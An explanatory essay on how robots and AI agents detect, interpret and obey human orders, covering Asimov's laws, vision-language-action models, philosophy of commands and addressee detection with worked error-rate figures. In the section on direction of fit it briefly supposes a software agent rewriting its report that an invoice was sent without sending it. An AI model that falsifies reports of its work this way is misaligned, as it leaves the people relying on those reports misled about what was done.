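# How robots and AI agents understand human orders given in words, gestures and tone

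## Orders to robots: the problem and the terms

Isaac Asimov's Second Law of Robotics is the best-known rule about how a robot should treat human orders. Asimov, an American science-fiction writer, introduced it in his 1942 story "Runaround" as one of three laws built into his fictional robots. It requires a robot to do whatever a person orders, unless doing so would break the First Law. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. The Third Law requires a robot to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two.

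The law does not cover how a person gives an order or how a robot would work out what it was. Robin Murphy and David Woods, two researchers who study how people work with machines, drew attention to this gap in 2009 and proposed a replacement law based on people's roles instead of obedience. Asimov's robots relied on understanding speech. People also give orders with their hands, and they use posture and facial expression to make an order clearer or stronger. Experienced teams use coded words and signals that an outsider could not follow. Levinson and Toni (2019) describe how, in ordinary talk, the pitch and loudness of the voice combine with movements of the hands and eyebrows, nods and even blinks to form one message, and sometimes the hands convey all of it. Here, an order therefore means any spoken, written or bodily communication by which a person tries to get a robot or a software agent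 to do something or to stop doing it.

Asimov based several plots on this gap. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as thought experiments in design and picked out one in which a robot receives the order "Pull [the bar] towards you firmly". "Firmly" doesn't specify a force, and the robot, which is much stronger than a person, bends the bar and ruins the controls. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947) an angry researcher tells a robot to get lost, and it hides in a room with 62 others that look just like it. In "Runaround" a man sends a robot to fetch selenium that his crew needs to stay alive. He words the order so casually that it only just balances the robot's unusually strong drive to protect itself, and the robot runs in circles around the selenium pool. The trouble in each story comes from what the speaker's words did or didn't convey, not from disobedience.

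### What has changed since 2009

In 2009 computers could transcribe speech with some consistency and follow language in narrow tasks with a fixed structure, but they could not handle free conversation. The obvious obstacle to the Second Law was therefore parsing, since a robot could not reliably identify a request in everyday speech.

That obstacle has mostly gone. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that takes live video, audio or text, talks with people, plans tasks of several steps and hands the movements to other software. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives an example of an order to Apollo 2, a humanoid robot: "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. In November, *Gemini Robotics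 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's successor to the model that moved the robot. A company's account of one order is weak evidence of how often such orders succeed, but it shows what kind of order a robot can now follow. This order is also easy in an important respect, because the speaker names the object, the container and the shelf.

The harder question now is whether the robot acts on what the person meant. A robot can do the right thing while making little use of the words. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the written orders given to two current robot models and measured how much each change affected the movements the models produced. Reversing a direction, so that "left" became "right", had a large effect, and so did deleting the order. Substituting the name of an object that was not in the scene had comparatively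 little effect, whereas a person given such an order would stop and ask what the speaker was talking about.

### The parts of a robot that takes orders

A robot's *policy* is the part of its software that chooses each action from what the robot senses and what someone told it to do. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, defines it as a mapping, which in symbols comes to

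$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell, q_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the cameras show at moment $t$, $\ell$ is the order, $q_t$ is the robot's reading of its own body (some models leave this out), and $a_t$ is the action. $\theta$ stands for the numbers set during training.

In this formula, the order $\ell$ is a string of text, so a pointing gesture can reach the policy only through the camera image, and a sharp tone of voice can't reach it at all unless another component passes it on. The order also has no time index $t$, so it stays fixed while the images change, even though people often correct an order halfway through. Some systems partly address this by adding a planner that breaks the order into smaller ones and gives them to the policy one at a time.

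That planner is often a *vision-language model* (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text. According to *VISOR* (2026), a paper on testing robots, developers usually build a VLM by joining an image encoder to a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and training the combination on enormous collections of pictures with matching text. In a robot, the VLM handles perception and high-level reasoning. Given a view of a table and an order to clear it, a VLM might produce "pick up the cup" as a next step. Since its output is text, another part of the system has to move the arm.

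A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns camera images and an order directly into robot movements, so it is one kind of policy. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines the term strictly and excludes systems in which a VLM only selects from ready-made skills, because they do not generate the control commands themselves. Developers usually make a VLA by adding a part that produces actions to a VLM. In $\pi_{0.5}$, one of the two models that Wulff and Cangelosi studied, the VLM has about 3 billion parameters and the action part has 300 million. The action part has no direct access to the order or the cameras and works only from what the VLM passes to it.

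Many robots use a VLM to talk and plan and a VLA to move. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a different arrangement, used in a simulated housework contest. The team's entry was built mainly on a version of $\pi_{0.5}$, but for 14 of the tasks the team gave control to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. The agent could solve some tasks that the team's trained policy could not.

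*Grounding* is the linking of words or gestures to particular objects, places and actions in the world. When someone says "the cup", the robot has to connect the phrase to a particular cup in a particular place. Neither of the VLAs in Wulff and Cangelosi's study has a separate component for this. Any linking they do comes from the VLM's training and any later training on robot data, and if the VLM gets it wrong, the action part has nothing else to check against. Psychologists also use "grounding" for the work two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other. Their other term for this, reaching common ground, avoids confusion between the two meanings.

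### From hearing an order to accepting it

The psychologist Herbert Clark divided reaching common ground into four stages. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, illustrate them with a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Beth whether she was there when "they erected the new signs". Beth has to attend to his voice, identify his words, understand what he means by them, and consider his question as something to answer. She gets stuck at the third stage because she doesn't know which signs he means, so she asks. Alan explains that he means some little notice boards, and she answers no.

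Alan learns more from her "no" than that she wasn't there. Nobody can sensibly answer a question without understanding it, or understand it without hearing the words, so a fitting answer is evidence that every earlier stage succeeded. Clark called this downward evidence. It works well between people, but a robot's correct action is much weaker evidence, since a VLA may reach for the right object mostly because of how the scene looks and make little use of the words.

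Clark's last stage also fails to separate understanding an order from agreeing to carry it out. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, a paper on robots that refuse orders, describe this stage as grasping the speaker's intention. But a robot may understand that "Could you deliver the package?" is a request, not a question about its abilities, and still not agree to deliver anything. They therefore adopt a distinction from Schlöder (2014), in *Uptake, Clarification and Argumentation*. *Weak uptake* is the hearer's grasp of what the speaker intends. *Strong uptake* is the further step in which the hearer accepts or rejects it, and an order takes effect only if the hearer accepts it.

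Schlöder argues for treating the stages as separate because people ask different questions depending on where they are stuck. The last three questions in this table are his examples of possible replies to "Can you get the butter?"

| Stage | What the hearer has to do | What a stuck hearer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | Notice the speaker | "Are you talking to me?" |
| Perceiving | Make out the words or the gesture | "What did you say?" |
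| Understanding | Work out the literal meaning | "Salted or unsalted?" |
| Weak uptake | Grasp what the speaker wants | "Should I bring it to you?" |
| Strong uptake | Accept or reject it | "Why would I bring it to you?" |

Each kind of uptake brings its own obligation. A hearer who has understood a request must reply, though the reply may be a refusal or a further question. A hearer who has accepted the request must carry it out, and this obligation lasts until the job is finished or has failed. Someone who accepts an instruction to be careful, for example, must be careful throughout the job. Under Asimov's Second Law, a robot that has understood an order is already bound to obey it, whether or not it has accepted, unless obeying would conflict with the First Law. The Second Law does not cover anything above the last row of the table, though the robot needs all of it to obey.

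In practice, some failures could fit either of two rows, though the stages are still a good guide to what can go wrong. *Clarification Requests at the Level of Uptake*, by Schlöder and Fernández, discusses an example in which one person instructs another in building a paper airplane. The instructor says "you have to put these in between there", and the follower asks "in between how?" Earlier researchers had classified this question under uptake, since the follower seems willing and only needs to know more about what to do. It could just as well be a question about what "in between" means.

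They also suggest a sequence for addressing the robot's problems. First, someone has to define what counts as obeying. The robot then has to notice an order and identify who gave it. It has to turn the words into actions, and its builders have to check that the words caused those actions. Pointing can supply details the words leave open, and tone of voice or a facial expression can change their force. Expert teams manage with very few words. The robot has to infer or ask about what the speaker left unsaid, then carry out the order or refuse it, depending on conditions such as ability, role and permission.

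People often work out an order together while it is being given, with the speaker correcting what the hearer is about to do. Clark and Krych had 28 pairs of students assemble ten Lego models each, with one student, the director, telling the other what to build. Half the directors could see the builder's blocks and hands. Ten more directors recorded their instructions on tape for builders who listened later. Pairs were much slower when the director could not see the work, and builders who had only a tape made many more errors. When the director could see the blocks, builders would hold one up or poise it over a spot, and directors often changed their instructions mid-sentence in response.

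### One order in a kitchen

Suppose a robot is working in a kitchen. A person points and says sharply, "Not that one. Put this over there." None of these seven words names an object or a place. Before it moves, the robot has to work out at least the following.

- Is the person talking to the robot, and is this someone whose orders it should follow?
- What were the words? With a tap running, "this" and "these" are easy to confuse.
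- Which thing is "that one"? Probably whatever the robot was reaching for, if it was reaching for something.
- Which thing is "this"? The person may have pointed only once, and the finger could belong with "this" or with "there".
- Where exactly is "over there"? A finger gives a rough direction, and the robot needs a particular spot with enough room on it.
- Why the sharp tone? The person may be annoyed at a mistake or in a hurry, or may have seen that the pan is hot.
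- What did the person leave out? If the robot is already holding the wrong thing, it has to put it somewhere, and a full cup has to stay upright without anyone mentioning it.
- Is the robot sure enough to act, or should it ask?
- Can it do this safely, and should it?

"Not that one" is an order to stop, and the robot can often comply by holding still before it has worked out anything else. For "Put this over there", the robot has to work out which object is meant and where it should go before it can begin.

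## What it takes to obey an order

Suppose the kitchen robot puts every pan on the back shelf, whatever anyone tells it. If a person hands it a pan, points at that shelf and says "Put this over there", the robot will do what the person ordered, but it won't be obeying. Robert Paul Wolff, an American political philosopher, made this distinction in 1970. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), he wrote that obedience is doing what someone tells you to do "because he tells you to do it".

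The difference matters in practice even to people who don't care about a robot's motives. A robot that complies by luck will fail as soon as somebody wants the pan on a different shelf, and nobody can predict this from watching it succeed once.

### Orders as reasons

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, asked what kind of reason an order is supposed to give the hearer. Hart (1997), in *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, the Spanish translation of a chapter he published in English in 1982, identified two features. One is that the reason is *peremptory*, meaning that the speaker intends it to cut off the hearer's own deliberation about whether to act. Even a very strong reason is weighed against others, but a commander wants the hearer to act without weighing reasons at all. On Hart's account, if the hearer won't treat the order as settling the matter, the commander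 can fall back on threatening punishment, which gives the hearer a further reason to weigh.

The other feature is *content-independence*. A reason for shutting a window normally has something to do with shutting it, such as the cold, but "because I told you to" would serve equally well as a reason for opening it. Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* makes this more precise with the example of a parent who tells a child to go to bed. If the parent says "Eat your peas" instead, the child still has an obligation, but a different one. If a stranger tells the child to go to bed, the child has no obligation. So who gives the order determines whether there is a reason to act and how strong it is, while the content determines only which act the reason favors.

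A robot can respond to an order's content while ignoring its source, or the reverse. If it clears the table for anybody who asks, it is ignoring the source. If it recognizes its owner's voice but then does whatever it usually does at that hour, it is ignoring the content.

Hart was describing what a commander intends, but hearers may respond differently. They may refuse, comply only after weighing the likely punishment, or do what was ordered because they already meant to. A hearer responds as the commander intended only by taking the order as settling the matter.

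Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher whose work had influenced Hart's chapter, asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His solution, as Owens explains in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, is that by letting someone else decide, you may be more likely to do what you ought to do anyway. Kirby (2017) sets out the conditions for this in more detail in *The Service Conception*.

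- The hearer would act better, judged by the reasons that already apply to the hearer, by following the authority's orders than by not following them.
- In this matter, acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority bases its orders on an honest attempt to weigh those same reasons.

A mountain guide who orders a hiker to turn back could meet all of these conditions. The guide knows the snow better, a mistake could be fatal, and the guide is thinking of the hiker's safety rather than personal convenience. Raz held that such an order gives the hiker an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, such as wanting to see the summit.

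Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers the wrong kind of reasons for authority. A spendthrift might do much better by following a frugal friend's every instruction, but that doesn't give the friend a right to issue them. Other philosophers accept that an order can exclude some reasons but doubt that it is ever sensible to ignore a valid reason completely. They propose that an order creates only a presumption, which the hearer can set aside given good enough evidence against it.

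Raz's account doesn't fit robots well, because it justifies authority by the good it does to the one who obeys, and people don't give robots orders for the robots' benefit. The idea of a presumption fits better. An order should settle which shelf the pan goes on, since the purpose of the task is to satisfy the person's preference, but the robot should still take account of a child's hand on the shelf.

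### Orders as speech acts

A hearer must recognize an order as an order before treating it as a reason to act. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, worked on this problem in *How to Do Things with Words*, published in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates it with "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. The words and their literal content are the same in each case, but the *illocutionary force* differs, which is Austin's term for the kind of act the speaker performs in saying them.

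Austin also described *felicity conditions*, which must hold for such an act to be performed properly. When one fails, the result may be a *misfire*, in which the speaker doesn't perform the act at all, or an *abuse*, in which the speaker performs it defectively. If someone with no authority to name a ship breaks a bottle on it and says the words, the act misfires and the ship still has no name. A promise the speaker doesn't intend to keep is an abuse. In a case from Hart's chapter that is harder to classify, a sadistic sergeant-major gives a muddled recruit order after order, hoping he will slip up and earn a punishment. Hart doubted that these are really orders. They look more like abuses than misfires, since the recruit would certainly be in trouble for ignoring them. Either way, a recruit who carries them all out frustrates the sergeant's aim.

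In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the American philosopher John Searle, who developed Austin's ideas, classed orders as *directives*, which are attempts by a speaker to get a hearer to do something. Requests, invitations and questions are directives too. Often the speaker's position makes a directive an order. A general who asks a private to clean the room has probably given an order, but a private who asks a general has not. The position needn't be official, since an armed robber can also order people to raise their hands.

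Directives also have what Searle called a *direction of fit*, in that the listener is supposed to make the world match the words. He borrowed his illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes around a supermarket with his wife's shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the end the two lists are identical. If the detective wrote "bacon" but the man took pork chops, the detective can fix the mistake by correcting his list. The shopper can't fix the same mistake by editing his, because he was supposed to buy what was on it.

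Orders work like the shopper's list. The hearer satisfies an order by changing the world to match it, so a cup on the wrong shelf has to be moved. A software agent's report that it has sent an invoice is more like the detective's list. The agent can make the report agree with the task by rewriting the report, but that doesn't help the person who wanted the invoice sent.

Fully obeying an order means doing what it says because of the order. In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle describes a man who is ordered to leave the room, replies that he was leaving anyway and certainly not because of the order, and then leaves. He hasn't disobeyed, but he hasn't fully obeyed either. Searle reaches Wolff's point from the study of language instead of politics. *Searle, John* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that Searle derived the conditions for satisfying a speech act from those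 of the matching mental state. For an order, that state is the speaker's desire. This helps explain what went wrong when Asimov's robot pulled the bar "firmly" and bent it. Its act arguably fitted the words, but it didn't fit what the speaker wanted.

### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the Danish philosopher Alf Ross showed a problem with applying ordinary logic to orders. One statement entails another when the second has to be true if the first is. Since an order is either satisfied or not, much as a statement is either true or not, we might say that one order entails another when anything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. By that rule, "Post the letter" entails "Post the letter or burn it", although someone told to post a letter has not been given the option of burning it.

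Let $p$ stand for "the letter is posted" and $q$ for "the letter is burned". If $p$ is true, then "$p$ or $q$" is true as well. Writing $!p$ for the order to make $p$ true, the analogue gives

$$p \models p \lor q \quad\text{and therefore}\quad !p \models\ !(p \lor q)$$

So "Post the letter" entails "Post the letter or burn it". A hearer can satisfy the second order by burning the letter, but then nobody can satisfy the first.

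The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought the inference was valid and only sounded wrong. On his view, the original order is still in force, so burning the letter violates it. The derived order is misleading because people who say "post it or burn it" normally mean that the hearer may choose. This reply works well for a hearer who remembers the original order. It works less well for a robot with a separate planner, because a policy that receives only the derived order cannot check it against the original.

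Ross's inference loses part of what the speaker asked for. Planning also needs the reverse inference, from an order to an act that would be enough to satisfy it. Anthony Kenny, another British philosopher, proposed such a logic in the 1960s. It counts an act as satisfactory if doing it guarantees the goal. Posting everything on the desk would therefore be a satisfactory way to post the letter, even though it also posts the passport lying next to it. The logic allows acts with effects the speaker never wanted.

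Some linguists avoid the first problem by treating an order as an addition to a to-do list. When the hearer accepts "Post the letter", they add posting the letter to the list, but they don't add another task just because it follows logically from that one. The passport is still at risk, because the list doesn't include instructions for carrying out the tasks sensibly.

### Wittgenstein on the gap between order and act

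Adding those instructions would not obviously help, because the hearer would have to understand them too. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He observed that an order is only sounds or ink marks, so it can seem that an act of understanding has to fill the gap between the order and its execution. If someone raises an arm to show another person what to do, the other person still has to know that the movement is meant to be copied and is not, say, a greeting. Any explanation of the gesture would be another sign that the person has to understand.

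Wittgenstein's best-known example is a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. He does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits his reading of "add 2" as well as it fits the teacher's. If obeying always required an interpretation, some interpretation could make any act fit any order, and there would be no difference between obeying and disobeying.

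Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show it in what they go on to do. He compared following a rule to obeying an order, because people are trained to react to both in a particular way. In one of his examples, a builder calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant brings the one he has learned to bring. But Wittgenstein didn't think a trained reaction was enough. A person follows a signpost only where there is a regular custom of using signposts, he argued, and an order couldn't have been given and understood just once in history.

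He also thought that part of the gap was an illusion. If the order is "raise your arm", raising your arm is just what English speakers call carrying it out. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was making a sceptical argument about meaning or trying to dispel one.

A VLA resembles the builder's assistant in that its developers train it on examples that pair orders with movements, without writing down a rule for what "slab" means. If Wittgenstein was right, learning this way doesn't by itself rule out understanding, since human understanding also rests on training and not on an endless supply of interpretations.

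A robot can learn the wrong meaning of an order even when every training example is correct. If the cup is always the object nearest to the robot, "pick up the cup" and "pick up the nearest thing" fit every example equally well, and more examples of the same kind won't separate the two. The developers need a scene in which another object, such as a fork, is nearer than the cup. If the robot is told to pick up the cup and picks up the fork, its action is consistent with its training, but it is still a mistake, because the standard is how people use the word "cup", and the training set is only a sample of that use.

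### Can a machine obey at all?

One could still object that a machine has no will and so doesn't obey anything. *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition* (Blum, 2016) calls obeying orders the essence of a machine, in the sense that a computer program follows its algorithm. Hart's account doesn't apply to obedience in this sense. A thermostat, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heat the room, so turning its dial can't cut deliberation off, and the thermostat only conforms to the setting.

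The best reply to the claim that machines can only conform to orders starts from a detail Blum notices in "Little Lost Robot". Asimov's robots are supposed to defend the carrying out of their orders as well as carry them out, which makes sense only if something can get in the way and the robot has a second plan. Real agents are now in roughly that position. They have earlier orders, standing instructions from their developers and habits from training, and a new order may or may not override these. If it does, and the agent doesn't reconsider whether the task is worth doing, the order plays the role Hart gave to a peremptory reason. This doesn't settle whether the agent has *accepted* the order as a person would, but it does show that machines differ in how they treat orders, which the original claim leaves out.

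Searle made a different objection in 1980 with his Chinese Room. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write replies. His answers are so good that they take him for a native speaker, though he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer also only manipulates symbols by rule, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man inside it doesn't. Searle answered that if he memorized the rulebook, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. He answered that the cameras would only send him more symbols.

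Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, turned this into a problem for engineers in 1990. He compared a symbol system to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters. His solution to this *grounding* problem was to connect some basic symbols to categories learned through the senses and build the rest from those. A system that can recognize horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from a description. VLAs partly address the problem, because their training connects words with camera images and movements.

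Wulff and Cangelosi's robot models reacted comparatively little to the name of an object that wasn't in the scene, which suggests that the word was only loosely connected to what they did. Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't help diagnose this weakness, because it assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If he was right, a robot that always fetched the correct cup would still understand nothing, even though it did what it was told. Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect words to the things they refer to, is the one that leads robots to make practical mistakes.

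A post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities argues that a robot that could really understand orders could not be guaranteed to obey them. Any sentence has endless possible interpretations, and any situation contains endless facts that might be relevant. To obey Asimov's laws, a robot would have to pick a sensible option from an unlimited range. The blogger suspects that a robot with this ability would also be able to choose whether to obey, though he admits he has no conclusive argument. In the comments, readers suggested building in something like an emotion, so that the thought of disobeying would repel the robot. One of them conceded that this probably wouldn't work every time.

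A better reply is that a robot can choose among a vast number of means without being able to choose its ends. A chess program searches millions of positions but has no option of trying to lose. The argument still partly holds, because even without free will a robot can have latitude in deciding what counts as causing harm. The post describes three robots that hold a heavy weight above a person and agree to let go together. Each reasons that it is innocent, because the weight would have stayed up if the other two had held on. Clarke makes a related point about orders: words have no single literal meaning that a robot could read off, so it has to use judgment. A manufacturer could guarantee at most that a robot will do what it takes its orders to be.

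### Who is responsible when a robot misunderstands

If a robot can obey only as well as it understands, it is odd to impose a duty to obey on a robot that can't understand. Raz's later work provides a premise for this view. As Kirby reports, Raz argued that people can reliably follow an authority only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what the orders are. Kirby questions whether they need reliable beliefs about who has authority, since a person can conform quite reliably out of fear without thinking that the authority is legitimate. His objection doesn't affect the second requirement, because even a terrified person has to know what the order is.

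The argument starts from the premise that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Obeying an order means doing something because of the order, which requires recognizing and understanding it. A robot that can't do this therefore can't have a duty to obey, and the Second Law requires something the robot can't do.

The duty doesn't automatically pass to somebody else. If a toddler can't follow an evacuation order, the adults have to carry the toddler out because they are there and able to do it. Murphy and Woods gave a reason for the duty to fall on people when a robot is involved, using a distinction from *Moral Machines*, a book on machine ethics. Asimov's laws depend on *functional morality*, which assumes that robots have enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions themselves. *Operational morality* connects what a robot does to the decisions, assumptions and investments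 of the people who design, buy, deploy and handle it. These people chose to put a machine where others would give it orders, and they were able to find out beforehand how well it understood them.

Murphy and Woods wrote this when robots were poor at language, but they thought the argument would hold however autonomous robots became. After an accident, people look for whoever set the machine up badly, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it. Being accountable means having to explain oneself and face the consequences if the explanation isn't good enough. A robot can now produce a fluent explanation of why it dropped a pan, but it can't face consequences if that explanation is inadequate.

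Operational morality doesn't determine how to divide blame. If a person waves vaguely and says "over there", and the robot puts a hot pan on a plastic tray, the speaker, the owner and the developer could each blame the others. Murphy and Woods noted that manufacturers still commonly blamed human error even when a system had been operating by itself.

### Robots and slaves

An old objection to making robots obedient is that it makes them slaves. "Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced work, and Clarke says the Second Law makes robots slaves to humans. The law even appears to require a robot to take itself apart if a person tells it to. Asimov made the comparison knowingly in "Runaround", where the engineers have given early robots "healthy slave complexes" and the robots call people "Master".

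Blum reads Asimov's stories as thought experiments about slavery and finds a contradiction in the idea of a perfect slave. Such a slave has to notice problems, work around them and keep the master's purposes in view, which takes judgment and some sense of oneself among others. Those same capacities make it wrong to own someone. In "Robot Dreams", a robot dreams that the only law is to protect its own existence, and that a man says "Let my people go". The man is the robot itself, and the company's expert in robot psychology destroys the robot for the dream. In "The Bicentennial Man", a judge asks a robot why it wants to be free, and the robot asks whether he would wish to be a slave.

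This is fiction, and it isn't evidence that any existing robot minds taking orders. Enslaved people were persons whose owners denied it, whereas nobody has shown that a dishwashing robot is a person. Still, the comparison with slavery raises problems for obedience as an ideal. Unconditional obedience wrongs a robot if it has a will of its own. If it has no will, praising its obedience is a figure of speech, and its owner actually wants it to respond correctly to what people ask. The comparison also undermines the assumption that more obedience is always better, since a machine that does anything for anyone is useful to thieves as well.

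### A usable criterion

Builders need something they can check without first settling whether robots have wills. Wolff's "because" provides it: the act must depend on the order, so that a different order would have produced a different act. In terms of the policy from earlier, keep the camera images $o_t$ and the robot's body readings $q_t$ the same and replace the order $\ell$ with another order $\ell'$ that calls for something else. A robot that takes orders should then satisfy

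$$\pi_\theta(o_t, \ell, q_t) \neq \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell', q_t)$$

A robot that puts every pan on the back shelf is not obeying an order to put one there, because it would have done the same if the person had asked for the front shelf. The robot's behavior has to be compared with what it would have done under a different order, rather than with no order, because a robot that was already heading for the back shelf might still have been ready to change course if told to.

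The inequality is only a minimum requirement. A miswired robot that goes left when told to go right also acts differently when the order changes, so the new act has to be the one the new order calls for. The change in behavior must also come from the order's content. Adams points out that a loud voice can be a reason to cover your ears whatever the speaker is saying, and a robot that starts work at any shout is reacting to the noise. Rewording an order without changing its meaning should therefore leave the act more or less the same.

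Hart's frightened subject would pass this test, and so would the man in the Chinese Room if the characters he handed out controlled a robot arm. The test can't detect motives or inner understanding. But researchers can run it on a real robot by changing the words and keeping everything else in the kitchen the same.

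## Noticing an order and checking who gave it

Rewording an order tests whether a robot can understand it, but the robot first has to recognize that it was given one. In a real kitchen, a robot's microphones mostly pick up people talking to each other, to the dog or on the phone, with a television on in the next room. The robot has to find the few remarks meant for it, which researchers call *addressee detection*. It also has to work out whether it should follow the speaker's orders.

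### Cues that an order is for the robot

The simplest cue is a *wake word*, a fixed name or phrase such as "Alexa" that a person says first. A small program on the device listens all the time and scores how closely the last second or so of sound resembles the phrase. When the score passes a threshold, the device sends what follows to a larger speech recognizer. This takes little computing power and keeps most household talk on the device. But the device can wake by mistake when people mention its name or say something that sounds like it. People also leave out the wake word when they are in a hurry. Someone who sees a robot reaching for the wrong pan will probably shout "Not that one" without saying the robot's name first.

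People often look at whoever they are talking to, so a robot can use its cameras to check whether the speaker is facing it. From across a room, the eyes are usually too small in the image to measure, so the software estimates the direction of the head instead. The direction of the shoulders is a coarser cue but is visible from farther away. These cues don't help when someone gives the robot an order while looking elsewhere, such as a cook watching a pan. They also mislead the robot when two people look at it while discussing a fault in it with each other.

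A robot with several microphones can work out where a voice came from, because the sound reaches the nearer microphone first. For two microphones a distance $d$ apart and a distant speaker at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the delay is

$$\tau = \frac{d \sin\theta}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound, about 343 meters per second. With microphones 20 centimeters apart and a speaker 30 degrees to one side, the delay is about 0.3 milliseconds. Two microphones alone can't separate a voice in front from one behind, so robots usually carry more. The direction of a sound shows where the speaker is, which isn't the same as whom the speaker is addressing. It is still useful for matching a voice to one of the people in view, and for discounting anything that comes from the television.

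The remaining cue is the conversation itself. If the robot has just asked "Which shelf?", "the top one" is almost certainly an answer, even without a wake word. A language model can also judge from a transcript whether a remark makes sense as an order to a robot. This works for "move your arm out of the way", but "can you get the door?" could be meant for anyone in the room.

Movements are harder to recognize as orders because they have no wake word. A person raising a palm may mean "stop" or may be reaching for a cupboard. Drivers know to treat a traffic officer's arm movements as orders because of the officer's uniform and position in the road. A person at home has no such markers, so the robot has to rely on whether the person was looking at it and what the robot was doing at the time.

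### What each kind of mistake costs

A robot can miss an order, or it can respond to something that wasn't one. After a miss, the person usually just has to repeat the order, though a missed "stop" could result in a burned hand. A false alarm may only make the robot turn its head, but it may also lead the robot to take away somebody's dinner because a television character told a waiter to clear the table.

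False alarms are hard to keep down because so little household talk is for the robot. As an illustration, suppose a household produces 5,000 utterances a day and 50 of them are for the robot. A detector catches 95% of those 50 and wrongly fires on 2% of the other 4,950. Both figures sound good, but over a day they give

$$0.95 \times 50 = 47.5 \text{ true alarms} \qquad 0.02 \times 4950 = 99 \text{ false alarms}$$

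About two in three alarms are false. The detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 2% to just under 1% for half of its alarms to be real, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be real.

Adding another cue is often easier than improving the first one that much. Suppose people look at the robot during 90% of the utterances meant for it and 10% of the rest, and that looking is, for now, assumed to be unrelated to the detector's mistakes. The robot could require both cues before responding or respond to either.

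| The robot responds when | Real orders caught | Real orders missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector fires | 48 | 2 or 3 | 99 | 32% |
| The detector fires and the speaker is looking | 43 | 7 | 10 | 81% |
| Either happens | almost 50 | almost none | 584 | 8% |

Requiring both cues removes nine in ten false alarms but adds about five missed orders a day. Letting either cue trigger a response is unworkable because people often glance at a robot for reasons other than giving it an order.

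The 81% is probably too optimistic. A second cue is most useful when it goes wrong in different situations from the first, but both of these cues can go wrong when people are talking about the robot, because they tend both to say its name and to look at it. If people were looking at the robot in 40% of the detector's false alarms instead of 10%, about 40 false alarms would remain, and only about half of the robot's responses would be to real orders.

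How sure the robot should be depends on what it is about to do. Let $p$ be the probability that the remark was an order for the robot, $F$ the cost of acting on something that wasn't, and $M$ the cost of ignoring something that was. Acting is better on average when $pM > (1-p)F$, which gives

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

On the original figures, the detector fires about 94 times a day while the speaker is looking elsewhere. About 5 of these are real orders, so $p$ is about 5%. If fetching the wrong thing is as bad as missing an order to fetch, the threshold is 50% and the robot should stay where it is. If missing a real "stop" is 99 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the threshold is 1% and the robot should stop. A designer who sets the same threshold for every order will get one of these cases wrong.

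The robot can also give a simple response, such as turning toward the speaker or lighting a lamp. A person who meant to give an order will then usually continue or repeat it.

### "Any human" or the right human

Under Asimov's Second Law, a robot must obey orders from any human being, provided nobody gets hurt. If a burglar orders a household robot to open the safe, it must obey him just as it would obey the owner. The law doesn't specify what a robot should do when two people give opposite orders.

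Murphy and Woods proposed this law instead: "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles." They rejected the idea that the human is always the superior and that everything a person communicates to a robot is therefore a kind of order. Under their law, the robot's relationship to a person determines how far it has to respond, if at all. It might ignore a hacker. If someone gives an order that exceeds their authority, the robot might politely ask them to have a superior confirm it. A police robot might instead warn them that interfering with it may be an offense.

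The relationship also determines how the robot responds. It might use ordinary language with casual acquaintances, and posture and hand signals with a trained team. "Respond" also covers people who give no orders. Murphy and Woods ask whether a robot in a hospital corridor should only avoid hitting people or should also acknowledge them, with an "excuse me" or a nod of its camera. Even somebody in the right role may not have complete control. When there are only moments to react, an aircraft's software may prevent the pilot from overriding the commands that keep the plane within safe limits.

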